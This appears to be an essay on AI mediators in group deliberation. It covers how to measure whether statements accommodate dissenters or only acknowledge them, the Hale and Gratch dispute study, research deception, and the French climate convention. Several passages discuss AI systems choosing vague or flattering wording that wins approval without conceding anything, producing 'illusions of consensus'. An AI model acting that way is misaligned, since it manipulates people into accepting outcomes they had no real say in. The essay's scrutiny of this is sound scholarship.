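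Endorsing a statement can also make people feel heard. Disappointing outcomes lower people's opinion of the process. One participant in Fulay and colleagues' study concluded that "they must have listened" when a decision went the participant's way, but would not have felt heard after a defeat. Taking part may also have side effects that influence both ratings, such as making people read the statement more closely. Imai and colleagues point out that such effects are a problem even if researchers measure them, because separating the causal paths then requires further assumptions.

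Averages can mislead even without any of these problems. Suppose taking part makes half of the members feel two points more heard, but feeling heard does not affect their endorsement. For the other half, each point of feeling heard raises endorsement by one point, but taking part does not change how heard they feel. The average effect of taking part on feeling heard is then one point, and the average effect of each point of feeling heard on endorsement is half a point. Multiplying these averages gives an effect of 0.5 points through feeling heard, although taking part does not raise any member's endorsement that way.

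Imai and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain the result away. In the example with cheerful members, the unexplained parts of the two ratings would need to correlate at 0.5. Researchers still have to judge whether such a correlation is plausible, and it often is when two questions in the same survey both invite favorable answers.

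Researchers could instead try to change the feeling directly, for instance by sending some members a message that thanks them and repeats their main point. But the message might also make the organisers seem competent, or remind members of their own argument. The experiment would therefore show reliably what the message does, but not that the feeling was responsible. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) warns that even experiments cannot overcome certain threats to this kind of inference. Knowing the message's effect may be enough for an organiser, who controls what is sent but not how people feel. The three versions of the statement have the same advantage, because they vary something that a mediator can write.

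### Measures that do not rely on endorsement

Researchers can also measure accommodation without asking anyone to rate the text. Before the session, Ruth divides 100 points between the changes she wants, perhaps 60 for voting at 16 in general elections and 40 for voting at 16 in local ones. Two scorers who do not know what any member wrote then record what the statement commits the group to. Her score is

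U = Σ (points for an issue × how far the statement goes towards her position on it)

where the second term runs from 0 to 1. If a trial counts as half of what she wants in local elections, the statement with the trial scores 20. A statement that keeps the age at 18 and mentions her argument scores 0, however graciously it does so.

The system can also draft a statement without Ruth's paragraph, and the scorers can compare it with the one that included it. If the other supporter's paragraph would have produced the trial anyway, Ruth's score is 20 for both statements. She got part of what she wanted, but not because of her contribution. Her endorsement can't show whether she influenced the statement or just liked the result, and Ruth probably can't tell either.

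Scoring by hand is slow, and language models are not yet a safe replacement. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested general-purpose models by having them judge summaries from the point of view of particular people, and the correlation with those people's own ratings never exceeded 0.4. A small model trained for the task did better, with an overall correlation of about 0.48 against 0.20 for the next best. But it learned from ratings by people who had just written down an opinion, so it may reproduce their pleasure at being mentioned politely as well as their judgement of how well the summary fit their opinion. The newest models may score better, but they would have the same problem if developers tune them to match people's ratings.

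Scorers also need to account for vagueness. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten deliberations, with two language models as judges. They found a trade-off between representing everyone's opinions and being specific enough for a policymaker to act on. Under the points system, a sentence such as "young people should have more of a say" scores nothing because it does not commit the group to anything, even though it might seem to represent Ruth quite well.

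An average score can also hide groups in which the minority got nothing. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) makes this point about the Habermas Machine, whose statements gave minorities some weight on average but are not guaranteed to do so in any particular group. Researchers should therefore report the lowest score in each group alongside the average.

Another test is whether people can recognise their own group's statement. Each participant would see it for the first time alongside three statements that the system had written for other groups on the same question, and try to pick it out. If 100 people guessed, about 25 would be right, so 35 or more correct answers would be hard to attribute to luck. People can recognise a statement they dislike, so the test does not depend on goodwill. But they might recognise it by a single phrase, such as one about tax, so the test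 is better at measuring whether a statement acknowledges their views than whether it accommodates them. It also works badly when all the groups think alike.

Researchers can also ask for the same rating again a month after the session. The text will be the same, but the pleasant feeling of having taken part may have faded, so a larger fall in ratings among participants than among outsiders would suggest that the process had raised participants' first ratings. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice in the same session to check their consistency, and a similar check would show how much change to expect from carelessness alone. The outsiders need to give a second rating too, because people may change their minds about the voting age itself over a month.

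In a quicker version, researchers tell people how the system used their paragraphs and then ask them to rate the statement again. In the invented example, members who took part but received another group's text rated it 4.6. If their rating falls to 4.0 when they learn this, the process effect depended entirely on a false belief. If it stays at 4.6, they may have just enjoyed the session. A fall below 4.0 would mean that learning they had been ignored is worse than never having been asked. Some people will lower their rating because they think the researchers expect it, so another group should receive equally detailed information that has nothing to do with their influence.

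Finally, researchers can attach consequences to the text. Ruth might choose privately between her group's agreement and a fixed alternative, knowing that the researchers will carry out the choice of one randomly drawn member. This would discourage answers given out of politeness, but it would not by itself reveal her motive, since people may accept a binding agreement because the process seemed fair. Researchers should therefore keep the four cells and replace only the rating with this choice.

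The consequences must also not reward agreement itself. In Parisi and colleagues' charity task, closer agreement gave a group more weight, so a member who cared about a particular charity could gain by moving towards the others even if they had not persuaded her. Agreement in that experiment therefore partly reflects that incentive.

### A dispute with known payoffs

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, scored agreements by the points they were worth to each side. Their mediator sent messages during an argument between two parties and did not write a group statement, but the scoring works like Ruth's 100 points.

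In the experiment, 164 people in the United States played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted a refund, the seller refused, and each had posted a bad review of the other. They could bargain over the refund, the two reviews and apologies. Before starting, each seller divided 100 points among these issues to show their priorities. Sellers could earn up to $3 extra, depending on how well the deal matched those priorities, and earned no bonus if either side walked away. The language model GPT-4o always played the buyer, with fixed priorities. Some disputes had no mediator, some had one of 50 untrained human mediators, and some had an AI mediator based on GPT-5. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most.

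Adding the two sides' points shows which agreements are better for them jointly. The buyer gave 57 points to the refund and 43 to everything else. The average seller gave about 39 points to avoiding a refund and 61 to everything else. If the seller gives a full refund and gets their way on the rest, the buyer scores 57 and the seller 61, for a joint total of 118. If the seller keeps the money and concedes the rest, the total is 82. If they fail to agree, the total is zero.

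| | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 55 | 47.3% |
| No mediator | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human mediator | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The gap between AI and human mediators was 10.7 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from about 30 points in the AI's favour to 8 points against it. To detect a gap of that size reliably, Hale and Gratch would have needed roughly 340 disputes with each kind of mediator.

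The AI's advantage over human mediators in joint points appeared to grow when the two sides cared about different things and so had more to gain from a trade, but the evidence fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The same pattern was significant for sellers' points (p = 0.04) but not for buyers' (p = 0.16). Failed disputes counted as zero, so the totals reflect both how often people agreed and how good their agreements were.

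In the same experiment, negativity in sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI intervened. Human mediators had no such effect. A language model scored the tone, and its anger scores matched human judgements only moderately. If calmer sellers were much more willing to accept a deal, the rate of agreement should have risen clearly. It did not, but the study was too small to show whether it rose slightly.

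Known payoffs have an important advantage over ratings, because a seller who felt thoroughly understood but accepted a poor deal still gets a low score. But the payoffs depended on the sellers' stated priorities, which were not stable. When Hale and Gratch asked for those priorities again after the dispute, the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.58. Some sellers may have changed their minds during the argument, or decided afterwards that they had never much wanted what they failed to get.

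The experiment does not separate process from content either. The AI suggested a trade at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators, and it also did more active listening, so either difference could explain its results. A follow-up could give some pairs an AI that only listens and restates each side's concerns, and others an AI that only proposes trades. This would test the distinction between acknowledgement and accommodation in a setting where the outcome has a known value. The follow-up would also need trained human mediators, and both parties would need to be human, since people may bargain differently when a language model plays the buyer.

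### Deceiving people about their influence

The condition in which people take part but receive a text built from other people's views raises an ethical problem. It works best if participants wrongly believe that what they wrote influenced the text, which means they have only pseudo-voice for the length of the experiment.

Researchers in this field already use deception of this kind, as in Bakker and colleagues' silent exclusions and Fulay and colleagues' staged votes. Sellers in the jersey dispute learned only after the experiment that the buyer was an AI. Ethics boards approved or reviewed all three studies. Parisi and colleagues, by contrast, told participants whenever a language model was present.

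The case for permitting the deception is that it does little harm and the knowledge is hard to get any other way. Ruth loses an hour, for which the researchers pay her, and gets a non-binding statement about the voting age that she likes slightly less. If nobody measures how easily people agree to something because they falsely believe they influenced it, organisers who exploit that belief will be harder to expose.

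But the researchers are deceiving her about whether her input counted, and many people care more about that than about the purpose of a survey. Someone who learns that her input was ignored in one consultation may doubt the next one, even if it is sincere. Deception also damages the research if participants come to expect it. One of the people Fulay and colleagues interviewed thought the vote might be "rigged". A participant who suspects that her paragraph won't be used has not really taken part, even if the researchers record that she did.

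Researchers can avoid most of the deception by telling people about the lottery. Everyone would learn at the start that the mediator will use only some of the paragraphs, chosen at random, and that they will find out at the end whether it used theirs. Outsiders would agree in advance that researchers may reuse their survey answers to draft statements. Nobody would hold a false belief, but the experiment would become less sensitive. If Ruth knows her paragraph has an even chance of being used, and the process effect shrinks in proportion, the effect falls from 0.6 to 0.3 points. Detecting it would take about 392 people per cell instead of 98.

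Researchers who deceive participants should explain the deception straight afterwards, let them withdraw their answers, and show them a statement that includes their view. These remedies are adequate when the statement has no consequences, but they would not be in a real consultation. An organiser who secretly dropped Ruth's paragraph to see how she rated the result would have taken away her say in an actual decision, and explaining this later would not give it back.

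## Acceptance without accommodation in theory and in practice

Ruth can end up agreeing without being given anything, even if the organiser keeps her paragraph in full view and nobody intends this result. This is hollow legitimacy, in which people accept an outcome because they seem to have been heard, although their input had little or no effect. But minorities in any democracy often have to accept decisions that give them nothing, so a lack of accommodation cannot by itself make their acceptance hollow.

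### Asking, acknowledging and blurring

The simplest way to get acceptance without accommodation is to ask people for their views and not use them. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes such a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. Elected representatives of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white were discussing where to put six small playgrounds. Several black representatives pointed out that the city planned four for the white district and two for the black one. An official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs. Most residents did not understand it, and they endorsed the plan unchanged. Federal observers could see that fairer options existed.

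In Denver, asking residents did change the plan. Officials had assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shops also gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the two sides agreed to create new credit institutions instead. Attendance figures and satisfaction ratings might have been the same in both cities.

A subtler route is to acknowledge a view without conceding anything. Ruth makes her argument about tax, and the statement mentions it respectfully but keeps the voting age at 18 for every election. Arnstein describes a father in Pennsylvania whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. He complained to a local anti-poverty agency because he wanted it to act on the hospital. Its board gave him attention instead, inviting him to its child-care sessions and promising that someone would telephone the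 hospital's director. A mention becomes hollow when Ruth mistakes it for a concession, but it can still be useful. If the statement records that two of the five want the voting age to be 16, she can point to that the next time the question comes up.

People can also agree on a text because they interpret it differently. Suppose the group statement is that the voting age should reflect the responsibilities young people carry. Ruth, who is thinking of sixteen-year-olds with jobs, reads it as support for 16. An opponent who thinks that real responsibility begins at 18 reads it as support for the present age. Both can rate the statement 6 out of 7, although their views are incompatible. Diplomats use such wording deliberately, and it can be sensible when both sides know what they are leaving open, but the agreement is hollow if each side thinks the other has changed its mind.

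Language models can produce such sentences easily. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) examines a 2023 experiment with Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out the statements that each group supports. The organisation behind Polis took a 2018 conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, and had Anthropic's model Claude write new comments likely to win consensus. According to one comment, everyone wants a safe, supportive and thriving community, and compromise can go a long way.

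The residents' own most popular statements were much more specific. They voted 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project should abstain from voting on it, and 606 to 25 that the municipal utility should offer its internet service to households. Leaving out those who passed, about 96 per cent agreed in each case, so a statement can be specific and still be widely acceptable. However, these were among the ten most popular of 896 comments, and residents who agree about internet service may still be divided on the voting age.

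The experiment is weak evidence about current models, because Claude has changed greatly since 2023 and was working from its own general summary of the comments. Residents never voted on Claude's statements, so nobody knows whether the vaguer wording would have won more agreement. The developers hoped such statements would make participants "feel understood", reasoning that people find common ground faster when they see their views reflected back. Connor warns that this could produce "illusions of consensus", in which a group thinks it agrees but has nothing it could act on.

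### When predicted approval selects the draft

Selecting drafts by predicted approval can favour a polite mention of a view over a concession to it. Suppose an AI mediator has three drafts on the voting age and predicts how strongly each member will agree with each draft, from 1 to 7.

| | Keeps 18, no mention | Keeps 18, mentions the tax argument | Recommends a local trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 7 | 6 | 4 |
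| Opponent B | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Opponent C | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Ruth | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Other supporter | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 4.4 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

Two of the opponents like the draft with the mention best, because it sounds balanced and requires nothing of them. It beats the silent draft by four votes to one and the trial by three to two, so it wins under the Schulze method. It also has the highest average. Both supporters would much rather have the trial, but a head-to-head count doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it.

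Two other rules would select the trial. A system that maximised the lowest score would pick it because its least satisfied member gives it a 4, compared with 3 for the mention. A system that counted the members who agree with a draft, meaning those who score it 5 or more, would also pick the trial, by four to three. But these rules also count a higher score equally whether it comes from courtesy or concession. If warmer wording in the mention raised both supporters' scores to 5, the draft that concedes nothing would win under all four rules. As a system gets better at finding phrases that please Ruth, offering her a trial becomes less necessary to raise her score.

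Members do not see this contest, because they rate only the drafts the system has already chosen. Ruth could give the winner a 5 without knowing that a draft with a local trial had narrowly lost. Arnstein noticed a similar problem in surveys of poor mothers, who asked for playgrounds because they assumed only something small was on offer. She suggests that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible.

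It is unknown how often real systems make this trade. In the Habermas Machine study, the revised statements gave the minority more weight than its share of the group, but the measure could not distinguish mentioning the minority's view from committing to it.

### The fear that fair treatment pacifies people

Arnstein ranked participation on an eight-rung ladder by how much power citizens have over the result. She regards the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, as substitutes for participation. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people may hear, speak and advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens share in the decision only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. By this standard, an AI mediator that writes advisory statements offers consultation or placation, however accurately it represents people.

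In Arnstein's cases, sham participation does not keep people quiet for long. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked 300 residents, many of them hostile, for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. After similar exercises over time, residents demanded control of the programme. Arnstein thought such shams were at the root of poor people's hostility towards officials.

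Psychologists raised the more troubling possibility that people might not find out, or might not mind. In 1986 Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw argued, as MacCoun reports, that culture teaches people to "focus on opportunities to speak rather than on actual control over decisions". A group that regularly does badly could then stay loyal to the institutions responsible. MacCoun also cites a 1952 essay in which the sociologist Erving Goffman described how con artists calm a victim so that he accepts his loss and goes home quietly. Goffman saw the same technique in shops' complaint departments and in the courtesy titles that companies give to failed managers.

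MacCoun gives an example from the courts. A colleague of his watched lawyers work out a settlement without their clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer warned that the client might refuse it because she wanted a judge to hear her. So the judge put on his robe, seated her in the witness chair of an otherwise empty courtroom and listened to her story. She then agreed to the settlement. MacCoun also reports that an insurance executive asked him and another researcher how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

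These anecdotes show that people in authority have noticed the effect, but not how often they exploit it. MacCoun concludes that fair treatment reliably makes people more willing to accept decisions, and that researchers have neglected the harm this could do. The best evidence for his concern is the goal-setting experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley. Students who were given a say only after the decision, and told that it was final, still felt more in control than students who had no say. The researchers warned that voice was even more likely to make a procedure seem fair when the decision-maker hides that people's input will have no effect.

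Other findings fit the pacification argument less well. If fair treatment mainly kept disadvantaged groups content, it should matter more to them than to others. MacCoun notes that ethnic minorities in general do not care more about it, and that those who identify weakly with the wider society care less. Many of the most reliable effects also come from civil disputes between ordinary people, where accepting the result has no clear effect on the social order.

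What people want from a procedure is also hard to establish. Before a decision they prefer whichever procedure seems likely to get them the best outcome, but afterwards they judge it by how well the authority treated them. The change may be a way of making the best of a loss, or they may have learned from the experience what matters to them. MacCoun does not decide between these explanations. He proposes that researchers compare people's beliefs about a procedure with what it does, and study the authorities who choose procedures as well as the citizens who go through them.

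The later Swedish experiments are somewhat reassuring, since changing the procedure hardly changed whether people accepted a decision. But each involved a single decision, while the pacification argument is about institutions that people deal with for years.

### Objections to AI mediation

Critics of the Habermas Machine have made similar charges, usually alongside broader objections to its idea of deliberation. Palomo Hernández addresses hollow acceptance most directly in his objection to how the system chooses its texts. He argues that a member who changes her position does so because an algorithm predicted what she would find acceptable, not because another member gave her a reason. He adds that the system succeeds only if it produces an agreement, so a discussion that ends in clear disagreement counts as a failure. This is partly overstated, because a statement can report that the group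 is divided and members can give every draft a low rating. But a developer who compares systems by endorsement has a reason to prefer one that glosses over a division.

In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra suggests why members might not notice. If they believe a machine is neutral, they may examine its text less critically than a human mediator's and treat its wording as a solution to their disagreement. The evidence for this is mixed. Outside raters did think the AI's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion. But German survey respondents expected less of a deliberation in which AI did the work, and several seniors in the South Korean experiment ignored the AI agent.

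In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Noema, Wichers makes the broadest claim, that any system built to maximise consensus will give too little weight to dissent. She argues that better training cannot fix this because choosing agreement as the goal is already a political decision. People who lose a vote can organise as an opposition and try again, whereas people who lose inside an algorithm have no standing. Ruth is in this position in the invented example because her side lost three votes to two in a contest she never knew about.

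Wichers is right about the danger, but the problem may be easier to fix than she suggests. Organisers could publish the drafts that narrowly lost and let a group vote to issue no statement at all. Developers could also reward a system for describing a disagreement in terms that both sides recognise. The system would still be maximising something, as she says, but it would no longer be rewarded for hiding dissent.

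Many of the critics' other objections would apply even to a mediator that accommodated everyone. Palomo Hernández complains that a language model and its designers choose the questions, that members never argue with one another, that parties and associations have no role, and that Google benefits from an attractive example of AI. Sætra thinks people build trust and empathy through the friction of dealing with each other directly. Wichers, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, holds that some values conflict permanently. If they are right, Ruth has missed something important even when the statement includes the local trial. But restoring direct discussion would not prevent hollow acceptance. The residents of Providence met in person and still endorsed the unequal split that some of them had objected to.

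### Why a loser can have good reason to accept

Theorists of democratic procedure would question whether the group owes Ruth any concession. She and the three opponents have to live under one voting age, and neither side is likely to persuade the other. They also disagree about what a fair compromise would contain. If a statement were acceptable only when its content satisfied everyone, any member could block it, and the existing voting age would stay in force, which here favours the opponents.

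The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people in this situation can still settle the question in a way that respects them all, by giving everyone an equal say and following the majority. Losing such a vote does not insult Ruth. A mediator that still insisted on a concession to her would give the views of the other three less weight than hers.

On this account, acceptance without accommodation is valuable, and it is normal for a democratic minority. If Ruth's side accepted only the decisions it liked, its opponents would have no reason to accept their own defeats. Guaranteeing every dissenter a concession would also encourage people to exaggerate their demands.

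Habermas's own theory supports much of this. As Palomo Hernández explains it, a decision that people reach through proper deliberation should be presumed rational. It may still be wrong, and anyone may continue to contest both the decision and the rules that produced it. Wichers similarly admires democracy because it "institutionalizes losing" and leaves decisions open to later revision.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that Ruth's acceptance must be hollow because she got nothing. But it only gives her good reason to treat 18 as the group's decision and abide by it, not to say that she personally agrees with it. If she rates the statement 6 out of loyalty to the process, and the organiser then counts her among its supporters, her rating is used as evidence against her own position. The reply also assumes that the procedure was fair, meaning that her view could have changed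 the result, nobody removed the alternatives beforehand, and she can raise the question again.

### Whether acceptance survives the facts

These conditions suggest a test for whether acceptance is sound or hollow, which is whether people would still accept the agreement if they knew how the mediator and the organiser had used their input. Researchers can measure this by telling people how their input was used and then asking for a second rating. As a moral criterion, the test is whether the organiser could tell Ruth the truth and still expect her to accept the result. Kant proposed a similar test for politics, holding that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only in secret.

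What Ruth would have to know depends on how the organiser or the system won her acceptance.

| Route | What she would have to know | When her acceptance could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Asking without using | Whether her paragraph could have changed the text | Someone considered her argument and had a reason to reject it |
| Acknowledging without conceding | That the mention commits the group to nothing | She accepts the majority's decision and wants her dissent on record |
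| Vague wording | How the other members read the same sentence | Everyone knows what the text leaves open |
| Selection by predicted approval | Which drafts lost, and under what rule | She thinks the rule is fair even though it cost her the trial |

The trust that Fulay and colleagues produced with staged votes would probably fail this test, because there was no real decision for people to trust. The plaintiff in MacCoun's courtroom is a harder case. If she learned that the judge had put on his robe only to get her consent, she might feel tricked and reject the settlement. But she might also say that she had wanted to tell a judge her story, had done so, and was content with the terms. Her acceptance would be sound only in the second case, and her agreement on the day does not show which case applies.

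The test can be too lenient. The students with late voice were told that the decision was final and still viewed the procedure more favorably, so their approval seems to survive disclosure. But their feeling of control suggests that they had not fully taken this in, so the test has to depend on what people believe after the disclosure, not just on what they were told. Even then, people who have learned to expect little may knowingly accept a poor procedure. MacCoun cites research in which members of disadvantaged groups readily accepted empty explanations for their situation.

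The test can also be too strict. Suppose one of the opponents withdraws his support when he learns that a seventeen-year-old's paragraph influenced the text. His acceptance depended on not knowing this, but the fault is his and not the procedure's. Other people might withdraw because they dislike AI, or because they would reject any decision that went against them.

The test is therefore better at detecting unsound acceptance than at confirming that acceptance is sound. If Ruth would withdraw her agreement on learning that nothing she wrote could have changed the result, she agreed because of a false belief, and the organiser cannot use her agreement to justify the result. If she would still accept, someone has to check separately whether the procedure gave her a real chance to influence the result.

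### The French climate convention

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate came close to a public version of this test. In April 2019 President Emmanuel Macron announced an assembly of 150 citizens, chosen by lot, to find ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. According to Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020), Macron promised to put the most fully developed proposals "without filter" to a referendum or a vote in parliament, or to enact them directly by regulation.

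This promise was about how he would handle the proposals, but members could easily hear it as a promise about the outcome. According to the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, it could mean that he would adopt the proposals as they stood, or that members had to write proposals ready for immediate use.

*Deliberating on Climate Action* (2021), a report by researchers who observed the debates, describes a strong emphasis on consensus that left little room for dissent. Members approved 149 measures, and Macron committed to following up on 146 of them. *Climate Assembly adopts recommendations*, an article on a German site about citizens' assemblies, lists some early results. In July 2020, the government announced two regional nature reserves and measures against wasted heat. A lower speed limit on motorways was postponed, and Macron declined to rewrite the preamble to the constitution.

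DW's *France's citizen climate assembly* (2021) reported that more than half of the proposals were missing from the climate bill the government presented in February 2021. The government and its critics also disagreed about what counted as carrying out a proposal. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* listed twelve measures that the government considered wholly or partly implemented but had left out of the 2021 budget bill, where the campaign group thought they belonged. One proposal was to promote compostable packaging made from plant-based and similar materials. The government responded by citing its recycling plans and €80 million to help local authorities deal with organic waste.

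Members held their last meeting by video at the end of February, with detailed information about what had become of their work. Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Analyse juridique PJL* (2021) compared the bill with the legal texts attached to the Convention's report and explained the legal effect of any differences in wording. Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Tableau du Groupe d’appui* (2021) added comments from experts. For example, members had proposed a carbon score for all products and services, which the bill turned into a broader environmental label. The experts saw an advantage in the change because the label would also take account of other environmental problems.

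The organisers then asked how far the government's decisions would help France approach the 40 per cent target in a spirit of social justice. According to the environmental news site Natura Sciences, 120 members took part and gave an average score of about 2.5 out of 10. Reports differ on their more general verdict. An article on Modern Ghana gives an overall mark of 3.7, while the consultancy Carbone 4 gives 3.3 for the implementation of the proposals.

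Members had spent seven working sessions on the proposals, with access to experts and the attention of the president. If having a voice were enough to pacify people, it should have pacified these members. Yet they gave low marks once they could see what had happened to each proposal. They may have judged harshly because the proposals were their own, but Carbone 4 points out that the bill's impact assessment also found that its measures would not be enough to reach the target. Members gave only one set of marks, so it is unclear how much the comparison documents lowered their opinion. They were also asked about effectiveness, so a member could give a 2 and still accept the law as legitimate.

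The marks also came before the law was final. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, followed the proposals for longer and found that the government had implemented 20 per cent of them and another 51 per cent in modified form, so it did not simply drop them, as is commonly believed. The government preferred incentives to regulation and responded more to detailed proposals. Some of the Convention's ideas were new to the established political debate.

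The degree of accommodation depends on how heavily the proposals were modified. With all proposals weighted equally, the government delivered about 30 per cent of the programme if each modified proposal kept a fifth of what members wanted, and about 61 per cent if each kept four-fifths.

In *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, a review of lessons from civic assemblies, Leighninger (2026) writes that even well-run processes often produce recommendations that go nowhere, but that recommendations tend to get further when officials commit in advance to a vote or a public response. The French government did commit in advance, and much of the resulting bitterness seems to come from the ambiguity of that commitment. Leighninger also points out that elected officials answer to the whole electorate, not only to the people in the room. A government may therefore have good reasons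 to reject an assembly's proposal, but it has to explain them.

### Recent consultations with software and AI

Reports on online consultations tend to be more precise about how many people took part than about what changed. From November to December 2024, a French consultation asked the public how to achieve the energy transition and reach carbon neutrality by 2050. *Synthèse des contributions du public* (2025), the January 2025 summary, reports 49,276 participants, 7,634 proposals and 1,156,351 votes. At most 15 per cent of participants can have submitted a proposal, so most can only have voted on what others had written. Participants cast about 23 votes each on average. These figures do not show whether the government adopted any of the proposals, and Arnstein complained in 1969 that officials used such counts as proof that they had involved people.

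Connor describes a civic association in a small Dutch city near Amsterdam that ran one Polis consultation and questioned the agreement it reported. Polis is promoted as a way to find consensus on controversial questions, and it identified several statements as points of consensus. The association's leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, could find no substantive connection between them and thought consensus was the wrong word. Polis had measured which statements attracted votes from each group of like-minded voters, and such statements need not form a coherent position. The association decided not to use Polis again, partly because of concerns about giving data to an American company, and began building its own alternative. De la Rive Box believes that people can reach consensus only by meeting and talking.

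The Japanese party Team Mirai used AI to collect views without trying to produce agreement. Before the 2026 lower house election, its chatbot explained the party's proposals to voters, answered their questions and asked what they cared about. Wichers reports that it received more than 38,000 questions and over 6,000 suggestions. Most parties were promising to cut the consumption tax, but a significant minority of voters doubted that a cut was wise, partly because the tax pays for social programmes. Team Mirai chose to represent these voters. It won 11 seats with almost 7 per cent of the vote, more than double its target.

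Wichers credits the chatbot with helping the party find these voters. The result shows that the position had support, but not that the suggestions caused the party to adopt it. A party that already opposed the tax cut might have taken that position without them. Nobody had to treat the chatbot's users as having agreed to anything. The party chose its policy in public, and people who thought it had ignored them could vote for someone else.

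The chatbot had limits that users may not have known about. The party published some of the chatbot's code, which included a list of blocked terms that restricted its answers on certain issues. The chatbot also ran on Claude, which has its own restrictions set by Anthropic. Wichers could not establish whether the party knew about the specific blocked words.
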